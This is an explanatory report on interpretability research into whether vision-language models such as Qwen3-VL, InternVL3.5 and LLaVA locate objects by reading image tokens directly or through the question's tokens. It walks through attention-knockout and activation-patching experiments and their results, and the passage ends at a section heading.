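# How vision-language models locate objects: reading the image directly or through the text of the question

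## How an image and a question become an answer, and the two possible routes

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. Given a photograph of a desk and the question "Where is the cup in the image?", it might answer "left". Most have an image encoder that turns the image into a list of vectors and a language model that processes those vectors together with the words of the question. Somewhere in this process, information about the cup's position has to pass from the image to the answer.

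Information about an object's position can reach the answer by two routes. In the direct pathway, the model draws the position straight from its internal representation of the image when it answers. In the text-mediated pathway, the position first passes into the model's internal representation of the question's words, and the model draws on it there. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, found that two of the three model families they tested answered the same kind of question through the direct pathway on simple synthetic images (one coloured shape on a white background) and through the text-mediated pathway on photographs.

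In "text-mediated", "text" refers to the vectors that the model holds at the positions of the question's words. The words themselves don't change, and the model doesn't have to write anything before it answers. It can carry the cup's position through these vectors and still give "left" as its very first word. Writing out a description of the desk before answering is a separate process, which a model may do with either route.

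### From the picture to image tokens

The simplest model to follow is LLaVA-1.5, described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used a small network to connect an existing image encoder to an existing language model, Vicuna, and trained the combined model using only public data. The encoder comes from CLIP, which was trained on images and captions to give an image and its matching caption similar vectors.

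LLaVA-1.5 first resizes the photograph to a square of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into a grid of 24 by 24 patches, 576 in all. Each patch is 14 pixels wide, so a cup of ordinary size covers several. The encoder turns each patch into a vector and lets it exchange information with every other patch, so the vector for a piece of the cup's handle may also carry information about the desk around it. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) notes that each vector still remains tied to one place in the picture.

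The adapter, a small network between the encoder and the language model, then converts each of the encoder's vectors to the size and format that the language model accepts. The results are called image tokens, and each one stands for a patch of the image. They take up positions in the language model's input just as words do, but they match no entry in its vocabulary. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes them as "soft prompts" for this reason. The language model also receives the grid of patches as a single line, row after row. In LLaVA-1.5, the patch directly below another one arrives 24 positions later, so a cup that fills one compact area of the photograph is spread over several separate stretches of the input.

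Two newer families follow the same plan with refinements. Qwen3-VL, from the Qwen team, merges each two-by-two block of encoder outputs into one image token. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), it also adds features from three levels of the encoder to the image tokens' vectors in the first three layers of the language model. Visual information therefore enters this model at several layers, but always at the image positions. InternVL3.5, which Wang, Gao and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory describe in *InternVL3.5* (2025), cuts a large picture into tiles, compresses the 1,024 encoder outputs for each tile into 256 image tokens, and adds a small version of the whole picture. In both families, an image token covers a larger square than a single encoder patch. The developers of all three families have released the weights, so outside researchers can examine a model's internal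 vectors and alter them while it runs.

### Question tokens, hidden states and attention

The model splits a question such as "Where is the cup in the image?" into question tokens, each a word or part of a word, and looks up a starting vector for each in a table. The full input is the image tokens followed by the question tokens, with fixed markers that separate the image from the text and the user's turn from the model's. The last position in the input is the final token. In a chat model, it usually belongs to the template that opens the model's reply, and the model predicts the first word of its answer from this position.

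The language model passes this sequence through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector for every token, the token's hidden state, and each layer updates that vector by addition:

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$. The term $f_i^{l}$ comes from a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, and $a_i^{l}$ comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* that attention is the only component of the language model that lets positions communicate. Any information about the cup in the answer must therefore have passed through attention at some point.

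Attention uses several heads in parallel. For a given token, each head scores every token that it may attend to, and a softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The head then forms a weighted sum of vectors derived from those tokens' hidden states. One token "reads" another when the second token's hidden state contributes to the first token's update.

A causal mask lets each token use information only from itself and the tokens before it. Before the softmax, the model sets the score for every later token to minus infinity, which gives that token a weight of zero. The mask comes from text-only language models, which learn to predict the next word and so must not have access to it. Vision-language models have inherited the mask, and *RI-Prune* (2026) gives the usual order of their input as system prompt, then images, then the user's question.

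Because the image tokens come before the question, the question cannot affect their hidden states. Those states are the same whether the user asks about the cup or the colour of the lamp, so they cannot single out the cup in response to the question. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) likewise states that only a question placed before the image can change what the model computes at the image tokens.

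Every question token can read the whole image, but only some can also read the name of the object. The tokens for "Where is the" come before "cup", so they cannot depend on which object the user means. "Cup" is the first position where the model has both the object's name and the picture. The tokens after it ("in the image?") can read the picture, the word "cup" and whatever the model has stored at that position, and the final token can read the entire input.

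After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for each entry in its vocabulary. If "left" has the highest probability, the model answers "left".

### The two routes as sets of links

The two pathways can now be defined exactly. Salazar and colleagues write $I$ for the set of image tokens, $T$ for the set of question tokens, $x_n$ for the final token, and $(x_i, x_j)$ for a link by which token $x_j$ reads token $x_i$.

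The direct pathway is the set of links from the image to the final token:

$$r_{I \to \text{last}} = \{(x_i, x_n) : x_i \in I\}$$

The text-mediated pathway needs two sets, one for each leg:

$$r_{I \to T} = \{(x_i, x_t) : x_i \in I,\ x_t \in T\}, \qquad r_{T \to \text{last}} = \{(x_t, x_n) : x_t \in T\}$$

In the cup example, the direct pathway needs only one attention step, in which the final token at some layer attends to the image tokens that cover the cup and gets the position from their hidden states. On the text-mediated pathway, a question token such as "cup" attends to those image tokens first, so its hidden state holds the position as well as the word. The final token then gets the position from that hidden state. This takes at least two layers, because each layer's attention works on the hidden states that the previous layer produced. If "cup" receives the position at layer 12,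 the final token can get it from layer 13 onwards. The position may also move between question tokens on the way, for example from "cup" to the question mark.

The final token needs information from the question on either route, because words such as "where" and "cup" specify what to look for in the image. The links from the question tokens to the final token are therefore active even when the model uses the direct pathway. On that pathway they carry only the request, while on the text-mediated pathway they also carry visual information that the question tokens have collected. Researchers can't distinguish these cases just by recording where each token attends, and this is a large part of why experiments on the subject have to interfere with the model.

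The architecture makes both routes available in every run, and a model could send the same information along both at once. Salazar and colleagues count only the patches in $I$ and only the natural-language words of the question in $T$, which leaves out the markers around the image and the conversation template. Some of those markers come after the image and can also receive information from it, so in principle they offer a third route.

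The model produces a word only after these steps. That word becomes a new token at the end of the sequence, and the model predicts the next word from the extended sequence. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of models that write out their reasoning, divides the tokens available for predicting a new word into three groups: image tokens, prompt tokens and the tokens generated so far. The text-mediated pathway concerns the prompt tokens, and for a one-word answer there are no previously generated tokens.

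### What, where, and where relative to what

Three tasks look similar but are distinct. Recognition means identifying what an object is. Localization means finding where one named object is in the image. The third task is identifying a spatial relation, which is the position of one object relative to another. The prompts that Salazar and colleagues used on synthetic images show the difference: "What is the shape of the object in the image?", "Where is the {object} in the image?" and "Where is the {object1} in relation to the {object2}?" The braces mark slots for object names.

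Localization and spatial relations cause the most confusion because the same few words answer both. If the cup is near the left edge of the photograph and a laptop is further left, the cup's location is "left" but its relation to the laptop is "right". The synthetic images do not separate the two in this way. For relations, Salazar and colleagues put one shape at the centre and another above, below, left or right of it, so the second shape's relation to the first always matches its position in the image. Although the question names two objects, a model could answer correctly by locating only one of them.

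The literature's terms often do not match the ones used here. "Spatial reasoning" often covers questions about one object and questions about two. Zhang and colleagues class "In which part of the image is the dog?" as a question about an object's attributes, although this report counts it as localization. Neo and colleagues use localizing object information to mean finding which image tokens inside the model hold that information.

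Localization answers also take two forms. One is a direction word (left, right, top or bottom). It is coarse but typically fits in a single token, so the prediction at the final token determines the whole answer. The definitions of the two pathways fit this case exactly.

The other form is a bounding box, a rectangle around the object that the model gives as the coordinates of two opposite corners. Qwen3-VL writes these coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1000, whatever the size of the image. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, scored such boxes by intersection over union, which is the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. If the true box is 100 by 100 units and the predicted box is the same size but 20 units too far to the right, they share 8,000 square units and cover 12,000,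 so the score is 0.67. That passes a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 0.7. A box takes several tokens to write, and the model can read the first coordinates while it produces the later ones, so evidence about how a model arrives at "left" may not apply to how it arrives at four numbers.

### Why the route matters

Vision-language models make mistakes about what is in a picture and where. One popular remedy is to increase their attention to the picture while they run, which requires no retraining. *See Only When Needed* (2026) describes a uniform boost to the attention on image tokens as a common design among these methods. *BOS Summary* (2026) lists several variants, some of which boost attention only in certain layers or on certain image tokens.

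Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?*, offer a clear example aimed at questions of position. Their method takes the scores that the final token gives to the image tokens, before the softmax, and multiplies them by a number $\alpha$:

$$A_{n,j} \to \alpha A_{n,j} \quad \text{for } j \in I$$

A value above one concentrates the final token's attention on the patches it already weights most, and a value below one spreads it over more of the image. A refined version chooses the value based on the model's confidence in its answer. In every case the method changes only the final token's scores, so the attention from "cup" to the image stays the same.

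Salazar and colleagues conclude that this kind of correction works only on the direct pathway. If the model has already stored the wrong position for the cup at the question tokens, sharpening the final token's attention to the image does not correct it. The change may also weaken the link from the question tokens to the final token, because attention weights add up to one and any share the image tokens gain comes from other tokens, including the question tokens. For tasks that rely on text mediation, Salazar and colleagues suggest intervening on the links from image to question or from question to final token. Their objection does not apply to methods that also change how the question tokens attend to the image.

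The same problem affects attention maps, which are commonly used to explain a model's answer by showing the image patches that received the most attention when the model produced it. On the direct pathway, such a map at least covers the right links. On the text-mediated pathway, the model reads the relevant image information earlier, at the question's words, so a map drawn from the final token alone can miss this step.

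## Experiments that block attention between image, question and answer

Attention weights alone aren't enough to distinguish the two pathways, so researchers block one set of attention links and check whether the model can still answer. Mor Geva and colleagues introduced this method, called attention knockout, in 2023 to trace how text-only language models recall facts. Much of the early evidence on the two pathways comes from this method, and different groups used it to reach opposite conclusions.

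### How a knockout works

A knockout adds entries to the causal mask, which already sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity. If $s_{ij}$ is the score that token $i$ gives to token $j$ in one attention head, the resulting weight is

$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij} + M_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik} + M_{ik}}}$$

where $M_{ij}$ is 0 for an open link and $-\infty$ for a blocked one. A blocked token also drops out of the sum in the denominator, so the other weights grow until they add up to one again. Suppose the final token gives 0.2 of its attention to the image, 0.5 to the question and 0.3 to everything else. With the image blocked, the question gets 0.625 and the rest 0.375. The final token has lost the image, but it also takes in more of the question than it normally would.

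Researchers run the model on the same questions with and without the block. Some count correct answers, and others track the probability of the correct word, which can fall a long way before the answer changes. They also have to choose the layers at which to block attention. Blocking it at every layer closes the link completely, while blocking it in a window of about ten layers shows the depth at which the link matters but leaves it open in the layers above and below.

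Blocking the final token's attention to the image is a much milder intervention than blocking the question tokens' attention to it. No other position in the input can attend to the final token, so cutting its links to the image leaves every other hidden state unchanged. If the model still reliably answers "left", the cup's position must have been available outside the image tokens in the normal run too. Blocking the question tokens from the image changes their hidden states at every layer, so the final token attends to states unlike those that occurred in training. If accuracy falls, the question tokens may have lost the cup's position, or the unfamiliar states may have disrupted the rest of the computation.

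### A summary in the last image tokens, or a direct reading

An early study by Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, examined how LLaVA and a multimodal version of Phi-2 answer questions that need outside knowledge, such as naming a film by the director in a photograph. The researchers measured how much each image token contributed, through attention, to the words that refer to the picture ("this director"). In LLaVA, the contributions came mainly from about the last 36 of the 576 image tokens, which cover the bottom row and a half of the picture. The causal mask lets these tokens read almost the whole image, so they could plausibly hold a summary of it, a step that neither of the two pathways includes in its simple form. However, the researchers measured these contributions during normal runs and did not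 block the links to test whether the answer depended on them.

Neo and colleagues did, using LLaVA-1.5 and 100 photographs that they had paired by hand with questions such as "What is on the bed?" They started the model's reply with "It is a", so that the next token had to name the object. Then they stopped the last row of image tokens from reading any of the other rows. Performance did not change at all, so the model did not need a summary in that row for these questions. (The 36 tokens of Basu and colleagues extend into the row above, which this test left open.)

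Blocking the final token from attending to the object's own image tokens did reduce the number of correct answers. With the block applied at all layers, 82% of the correct answers remained, and adding a margin of one token around the object lowered this to 67%. When the same block was applied to only ten layers at a time, it had no effect in the first ten layers and the largest effect in layers 15 to 24, where 82% remained. Neo and colleagues concluded that the model takes information about the object directly from the object's image tokens in the middle to late layers.

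The model lost a third of its answers when the final token could not read the object's patches, which is evidence for a direct link. But it kept the other two thirds, and the experiment can't show how. Neo and colleagues did not block the question tokens from the image, so the object's identity could have reached the final token through them. It could also have come through the words "It is" at the start of the reply, or through more distant image tokens that held some information about the object. The questions also tested only recognition, so the experiment doesn't show how the model says where an object is.

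### Blocking the question from the image

Zhang and colleagues tested the links that Neo and colleagues had left open, in the same family of models. Their main results are for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, and they found similar patterns in three other LLaVA models. They used six types of question about photographs, including localization, with an average of 920 examples per type, and analysed only the ones that the model answered correctly. For each layer, they blocked attention over a window of nine layers and recorded the relative change in the probability of the correct word, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.32 counts as −60%.

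Blocking the question tokens from the image lowered this probability at two depths. The first drop, in about the first five layers, averaged 60% across the six types. The second came around layer 10 and averaged 21% for four of the types, including localization. Zhang and colleagues then separated the image patches that contained the objects named in the question from the rest. The object patches accounted for most of the second drop, and the other patches for most of the first. They infer that the question tokens first receive general information about the whole image and then specific information about the objects in the question.

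Blocking the final token from attending to the question also lowered the answer's probability, by up to about 30% in the middle layers for questions such as "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?" Blocking it from attending to the image had almost no effect, except that the probability fell slightly for localization questions. Zhang and colleagues treat this direct flow as negligible next to the flow through the question, which is fair given the sizes, but it was visible only for questions that ask where a single object is.

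When a block covers nine of 40 layers, the final token can still read the image at the other 31, so despite the near-zero results, the model could still have a direct route that works at several depths. Another test in the same study narrows the range of depths. Removing the image tokens from the last 20 layers of LLaVA-v1.6-13B left accuracy on six benchmarks unchanged and cut running time by about 40%. The model had therefore taken what it needed from the image tokens by the halfway point, but the test doesn't show whether it did so directly or through the text of the question.

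The difference in windows only partly explains why the two groups working on LLaVA disagreed, because Neo and colleagues saw a loss of 18% even with a ten-layer block. The questions also differed. Several of Zhang and colleagues' question types offered two options, and Salazar and colleagues later found, with a different method, that listing the possible answers can change the route a model uses for recognition. The two sets of results can't be fully compared, because Neo and colleagues ran only one of the two kinds of block that Zhang and colleagues ran.

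Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (*What's in the Image?*, 2024) used a much larger model, InternVL2-76B, and a different task. They gave it 80 photographs with the prompt "describe the image" and compared its descriptions with and without attention blocked. Another language model listed the objects in each description, and they computed an F1 score, which is high only if the description made with blocked attention keeps most of the original objects and adds few new ones. Because the listing was imprecise, even descriptions that had hardly changed scored about 0.8.

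In one run, the researchers blocked the generated tokens from attending to the image but let the prompt tokens attend to it. The descriptions still named the main objects and scored 0.4. The researchers then reversed the block, so that the generated tokens could attend to every image token but the prompt tokens could not. The score fell to zero, and the model produced either an apology that it could not describe images or a repeated "I'm sorry".

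This shows that the model needed the links from image to prompt, but the apologies suggest that it failed more generally than by losing visual detail. With no visual information in the prompt's hidden states, the model responded as though it had received no picture. The block was also broader than in most other studies, because Kaduri and colleagues divided the whole sequence into image tokens, text tokens and written words, so their text group included the template markers and the final token.

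The same study also tested position more directly. After the model had processed "describe the image", the researchers asked it new yes/no questions but let it use only the stored states of that first prompt. It scored 53% on questions about position, compared with 80% when it had the whole image and 50% for guessing. Adding the 5% of image tokens that had received the most attention raised the score to 68%. Evidently, the tokens of a general prompt can hold the gist of a scene without usable object positions. A question such as "Where is the cup?" is different, because the model has the object's name while it processes the later question tokens.

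*From Vision to Language* (Testa, Wong and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to video. The researchers gave two 7-billion-parameter models 4,800 pairs of Italian sentences about 100 videos. One sentence in each pair was true and the other differed in a single detail, such as whether a girl walks on a carpet or a path. The prompt contained the instruction "Choose the correct description" and both sentences. The researchers then calculated which sentence the model was more likely to give as its response.

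For the spatial pairs, Qwen2.5-VL chose correctly 67% of the time with the video and 54% without it. Blocking the whole prompt from the video at all layers lowered accuracy by 11.75 percentage points, almost the full benefit of having the video. Blocking only the instruction changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, and blocking only the response lowered it by 0.37. The losses came from the two candidate sentences, where blocking just one lowered accuracy by 5.0 or 2.6 points. Results for LLaVA-OneVision were similar, and in both models nouns were among the words most affected by being blocked from the video. The visual information therefore seems to enter at the words that describe the scene. An instruction that names nothing in the video contributes very little, even though it states the task.

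*From Senses to Decisions* (2026) reports the same contrast for Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, which also takes audio input. Blocking the question's attention to both audio and video caused large drops in the middle layers, while blocking the final token's attention to them changed almost nothing. By 2026, some researchers treated the pathway through the question text as standard. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026), for example, describes the links from image to question as the dominant route in LLaVA-1.6-7B.

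### The same blocks on synthetic images and photographs

Salazar and colleagues applied the same blocks to three model families, using synthetic images and photographs from two collections, COCO and Visual Genome. They blocked each set of links separately, at all layers. They counted an answer as correct if the expected word had the highest probability among a short list of allowed answers, such as left, right, top and bottom. The table gives their localization results, and its last three columns show the change in accuracy in percentage points.

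| Model | Images | Normal accuracy (%) | With a black image (%) | Final token can't read image | Question can't read image | Final token can't read question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Synthetic | 100.0 | 24.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | COCO | 55.6 | 25.2 | +2.0 | −17.0 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Visual Genome | 55.7 | 17.7 | +6.8 | −20.9 | −3.5 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | Synthetic | 100.0 | 23.0 | −1.5 | 0.0 | −9.0 |
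| InternVL3.5-4B | COCO | 51.9 | 26.0 | +5.5 | −15.0 | −0.5 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | Visual Genome | 27.6 | 19.5 | +13.6 | −18.9 | +3.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Synthetic | 75.8 | 27.5 | −5.5 | −49.5 | −47.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | COCO | 46.4 | 25.6 | +0.3 | −21.1 | −19.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Visual Genome | 16.3 | 0.2 | +4.4 | −15.5 | −9.4 |

On photographs, all three models need the links from image to question, but none needs the links from image to final token. Over the two collections together, blocking the links from image to question lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's score by 18.3 points, while blocking the links from image to final token raised it by 3.6. On questions about the relation between two objects in photographs, blocking the links from image to question lowered its score even more, by 34.9 points.

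Models differ in how much accuracy they keep after the block. LLaVA-1.5-7B falls to within about a percentage point of its accuracy with a black image, on both synthetic images and photographs. Qwen3-VL-4B stays well above its own black-image accuracy. On COCO it still gets 38.6% right, compared with 25.2% with a black image, so some information about position reaches its answer without passing through the question's words.

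The gains are surprising because the model does better with less access to the image. Salazar and colleagues suggest that the direct pathway sometimes adds a noisy signal that competes with the signal from the question. Renormalisation may also contribute, because the final token gives more weight to the question tokens once the image is blocked. The largest gain, 13.6 points, is weak evidence because it comes from a test on which InternVL3.5-4B normally gets barely a quarter of the answers right.

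On synthetic images of a single shape on a white background, Qwen3-VL-4B scores 100% whichever set of links the researchers block, so its accuracy doesn't show which pathway it relies on more. Blocking could also make the correct answer less likely without changing the score. If the probability of "left" fell by half but stayed above those of the other three options, accuracy would still be 100%.

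The last column of the table is hard to explain with the text-mediated pathway. If the final token gets the cup's position from the question tokens, then blocking it from reading those tokens should harm performance as much as blocking the question tokens from reading the image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the harm is nearly as large for two of the three image sets. In Qwen3-VL-4B, performance on photographs drops by only 1.6 points overall. Salazar and colleagues suggest that the model may switch to the direct pathway, or that the information may travel through the template markers, which they never blocked.

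The final token needs the user's request on either route, and this block stops it from attending to any word of the question. Since Qwen3-VL-4B keeps almost all of its accuracy, the markers after the question presumably carry the request to the final token. They could carry the cup's position in the same way. They can also attend to the image, so the blocks on the image leave an indirect route open too. Salazar and colleagues report no run that blocks all of these routes together.

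The recognition results contain a larger problem. Salazar and colleagues conclude, mainly from experiments that exchange hidden states between runs, that all three families recognise objects through the direct pathway. Their knockouts on Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3.5-4B are compatible with this, because neither model loses any accuracy on synthetic recognition under any of the three blocks. But when LLaVA-1.5-7B's question tokens can't attend to the image, its accuracy at naming the shape falls from 100% to 24.5%, the same as without an image. Blocking the final token from the image lowers it by only half a point.

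Those two numbers are what one would expect if LLaVA-1.5-7B recognised shapes through the text-mediated pathway. The third block complicates that interpretation, because stopping the final token from attending to the question causes a drop of only 16.5 points. For localization on the same kind of image, blocking the two steps of the text-mediated pathway causes almost equal drops of 49.5 and 47.2 points. The question tokens in this model may need some general information from the image before any route works properly, which would fit the large early drop that Zhang and colleagues found in the same model family. The markers are another possible explanation. Either way, the evidence that recognition is direct is much weaker for LLaVA-1.5-7B than for the other two models.

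### Whether a link is needed and whether the model normally uses it

A knockout tests whether a model can do a task without a certain link. A model that passes may still rely on that link when nothing is blocked, because other components may make up for its loss during the knockout. Kevin Wang and colleagues described this in 2023 in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of the text-only model GPT-2 small, and called it backup behaviour.

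McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, examined how other layers compensate when one layer is disabled in a text-only model with 7 billion parameters. They gave the model factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". Then they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on unrelated prompts and measured how much every other layer contributed to the model's preferred word. In one example, disabling layer 18 substantially increased layer 20's contribution. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the preferred word's score, also lowered it less. As a result, disabling a layer often did less damage than the layer's own contribution would suggest.

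The developers had not used dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and might teach it to cope with missing parts. The compensation was only partial, so disabling a layer still lowered the score on average. Salazar and colleagues argue that vision-language models show a stronger version of the effect, in which a model that loses one pathway performs just as well with the other.

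Blocking the final token's attention to the image leaves the question tokens' hidden states unchanged, so any visual information the final token finds there is also present in a normal run. Qwen3-VL-4B recognizes objects as well with this block as without it, which shows that a usable copy of the object's identity exists outside the image tokens. The model may not normally read that copy, however, and the exchange of hidden states between two images indicates that it doesn't.

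The same reasoning applies to the earlier disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that the final token rarely needs to read the image, but this doesn't show whether it does so when it can. Neo and colleagues found that some answers depend on reading the object directly, but they can't tell which route supplied the others.

A large drop is more informative, since it shows that the model had no adequate substitute for the link, but it doesn't show what the link carried. When Qwen3-VL-4B loses 18.3 points on photographs, the question tokens may have lost either the position of the cup or information that the model needs to find the cup. To separate these possibilities, researchers have to leave the links open and change the information that passes along them.

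## Exchanging internal states between two images

Activation patching changes the information in a model's hidden states without blocking any attention links. Researchers run the model on one input and save some of its hidden states. They then run it on a second input and replace the corresponding states with the saved ones. If the answer switches to the one that fits the first input, the model was relying on information in the replaced states.

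Salazar and colleagues used a paired version of this method in their central experiment. Both inputs contain the question "Where is the cup in the image?", but the cup is on the left in one photograph and on the right in the other, so the correct answers differ. Because the question is identical, any difference between the two sets of question-token states must come from the images.

### How paired patching works

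In this example, the photograph with the cup on the left is the original and the one with the cup on the right is the counterfactual. The researchers run the model on the counterfactual and save its hidden states. Then they run it on the original and, at a chosen layer, replace the states of all the image tokens, all the question tokens, or only the final token with the saved ones. The remaining layers run as usual, and the researchers measure how likely the answer "right" has become.

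If the model answers "right" after the question tokens' states are replaced, those states held the cup's position at that layer, and the rest of the computation used them. If the model still answers "left", it is getting the position from somewhere else. The image tokens still represent the original photograph, and the final token can still read them.

The restoration score measures the size of the effect by comparing the probability of the counterfactual's answer in three cases: $p_{\text{orig}}$ on the original image, $p_{\text{count}}$ on the counterfactual, and $p_{\text{patch}}$ on the original after the patch.

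$$\text{restoration score} = \frac{p_{\text{patch}} - p_{\text{orig}}}{p_{\text{count}} - p_{\text{orig}}}$$

For example, suppose the model gives "right" a probability of 0.05 on the original photograph and 0.95 on the counterfactual. If the patch raises the probability on the original to 0.77, the score is (0.77 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.8, meaning the patch closed 80% of the gap between the two runs.

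Salazar and colleagues limit the score to between 0 and 1, so a patch that makes "right" less likely also counts as 0. They use only pairs in which the model answers correctly for both images, because a patch can't transfer a correct answer that the model didn't produce.

### The pairs of images

The synthetic images show shapes of six kinds and six colours on a white background. A program places the shapes on a three-by-three grid, and each task has 400 images. Paired images differ in exactly one respect. For recognition, the shape changes, say from a circle to a star, but keeps its colour and place. For localization, the same shape moves to another side of the image. For spatial relations, the outer shape moves to another side of the central one.

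Photographs can't be changed so cleanly. For localization and relations, Salazar and colleagues flipped each photograph horizontally and swapped "left" and "right" in the correct answer. The localization photographs come from COCO and Visual Genome. The relation photographs come from five collections, some of which contain staged scenes with two objects. For recognition, the researchers paired different COCO photographs that shared a question, most often "What is the person holding?", and started the model's reply with "It is a". This left only 61 usable pairs, compared with 1,770 for localization.

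Because the photographs are paired by flipping, those tests cover only "left" and "right", while the synthetic ones cover all four directions. Flipping also selects questions that the model finds easy. Qwen3-VL-4B answered 95.2% of questions correctly in the flipped COCO set and 97.2% in the flipped Visual Genome set, but about 56% in the full sets, which also include objects at the top and bottom. The results on photographs are therefore evidence of how the model locates an object when it succeeds, but they reveal much less about the route behind its mistakes, which someone trying to correct the model would want to know.

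### Whether the answer follows the image or the question tokens

In the main test, the researchers replaced the question tokens' states at every layer. The image tokens then encoded the cup's position as left, while any position encoded in the question tokens was right. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the question tokens. All other answers followed the image.

| Task | Images | Pairs (4B) | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
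|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localization | Synthetic | 200 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Localization | Photographs | 1,770 | 89.9 | 85.1 | 94.1 |
| Relations | Synthetic | 200 | 98.0 | 79.5 | 100.0 |
| Relations | Photographs | 959 | 91.4 | 98.7 | 99.1 |
| Recognition | Synthetic | 200 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition | Photographs | 61 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

For localization, the 4-billion-parameter model followed the image in all 200 synthetic pairs but followed the question tokens in nine out of ten photographs. The model and the wording of the question were the same in both cases. The different sets of directions can't explain the contrast, because the model never followed the question tokens in the synthetic pairs for any combination of directions, including left and right.

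For the other two tasks, the type of image made little difference. Answers about the relation between two objects followed the question tokens on both synthetic images and photographs, so a white background alone doesn't push the model towards the direct pathway. Answers naming an object almost always followed the image. The 3.3% for recognition on photographs is two of 61 pairs.

Salazar and colleagues write that a model consistently uses a single pathway within a given setting. This is literally true for synthetic localization but slightly overstated for photographs, where 10.1% of the 1,770 answers followed the image. Those cases could involve photographs that resemble the synthetic images, or questions on which the two sources carry similar weight. The overall percentage is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

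The patched model also kept working normally, at least on the synthetic images. There, the researchers recorded its first choice from the whole vocabulary, which was usually one of the pair's two answers and rarely an unrelated word. This is an advantage over a harsh knockout, which may stop a model from answering the question. After one, InternVL2-76B output an apology for being unable to describe images.

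### Where the position is at each layer

Replacing states at every layer shows which source the model follows. To find the layers at which the information moves, Salazar and colleagues also replaced each group's states one layer at a time and plotted the restoration score against depth.

For localization on photographs, the curves show that information about the cup's position moves from the image tokens to the question tokens and then to the final token. In the early layers, only patching the image tokens changes the answer. The question tokens don't yet contain the cup's position, and if researchers replace their states here, later layers still copy the position into them from the original image. In the middle layers, patching the question tokens brings the restoration score close to 1, while patching the image tokens no longer changes the answer. In the late layers, only patching the final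 token has an effect, because it now contains the position.

The declining effect of swapping the image tokens matters as much as the growing effect of swapping the question tokens. If the final token were still getting the cup's position from the image tokens in the later layers, replacing their states there would change the answer. It doesn't, so the model must have moved the position out of the image tokens by then. Relations between two objects produce the same three stages in all five photo collections and on synthetic images.

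On synthetic localization, the curve for the question tokens stays at zero at every depth. The same is true for recognition with the standard prompt, where the image tokens keep their influence deep into the network until it shifts to the final token.

*Getting to the Point* (2026), a study of how vision-language models count objects, contains a similar experiment that replaced only the image tokens' states with those from another image. Replacing them in the early layers changed the count, but when they were replaced in the final layers, nearly all answers still matched the original image. This result fits either pathway, because image tokens lose their influence once another token has received the relevant information from them, whether that token is a word in the question or the final token. Distinguishing the two pathways requires a curve for the question tokens, which the counting experiment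 lacks.

Patching one layer could miss information spread over several neighbouring layers, so Salazar and colleagues replaced the states at three consecutive layers together. The preferred pathway stayed the same for every task. They also repeated the one-layer experiments on two other models. InternVL3.5-4B had somewhat lower scores for the question tokens but the same overall pattern. LLaVA-1.5-7B differed only in that it used text mediation for localization on synthetic images too.

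### Changes to the prompt and the size of the model

The contrast between synthetic images and photographs also held across reworded questions and model sizes from 4 to 32 billion parameters. The result that fits this pattern least well is for synthetic relations in the 8-billion-parameter model, where about a fifth of the answers followed the image. That share is near zero in both the smaller and the larger model, so there doesn't seem to be a trend with size.

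The main experiments measure a one-word answer, but a model in ordinary use might begin with "The cup is located at the" before giving the direction. To test longer answers, Salazar and colleagues added those words to the start of the reply themselves and patched the words' states together with the question tokens' states. Localization answers followed the patched text 0% of the time on synthetic images and 87.7% of the time on photographs, almost the same as before. This is a limited stand-in for a model that writes a description first, because the model didn't compose the added words and they contained no visual detail.

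Listing the permitted answers in the prompt, for example "circle, square, star, triangle", did change the route. The standard prompt ends with an instruction to answer in a single word. With the list, patching the question tokens affected recognition. In the middle layers, the patch often made the model name the other image's shape, which never happened without the list. Recognition on photographs shifted in the same direction.

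With the four directions listed, the model still localized objects through the direct pathway on synthetic images and through text mediation on photographs. The list did make it more accurate. Its localization score on photographs rose from 55.7% to 72.1%, even though it now had to rank the correct word above every other word in its vocabulary, not just above the other permitted answers.

Recognition may have shifted because the listed words come after the image, so their tokens can attend to it. The token for "square" can pick up evidence of a square, and the final token then only has to match that evidence to the listed word. Testa and colleagues found something similar in video models, where visual information entered mainly at the candidate descriptions. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the tokens for "left" and "right" can also attend to the image, and listing those words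 didn't make synthetic localization text-mediated.

The effect of the list also limits the conclusions that the recognition results support. Qwen3-VL-4B recognises objects through the direct pathway when the question is open, but it may not do so when the same question about the same picture is multiple-choice.

### The question tokens on their own

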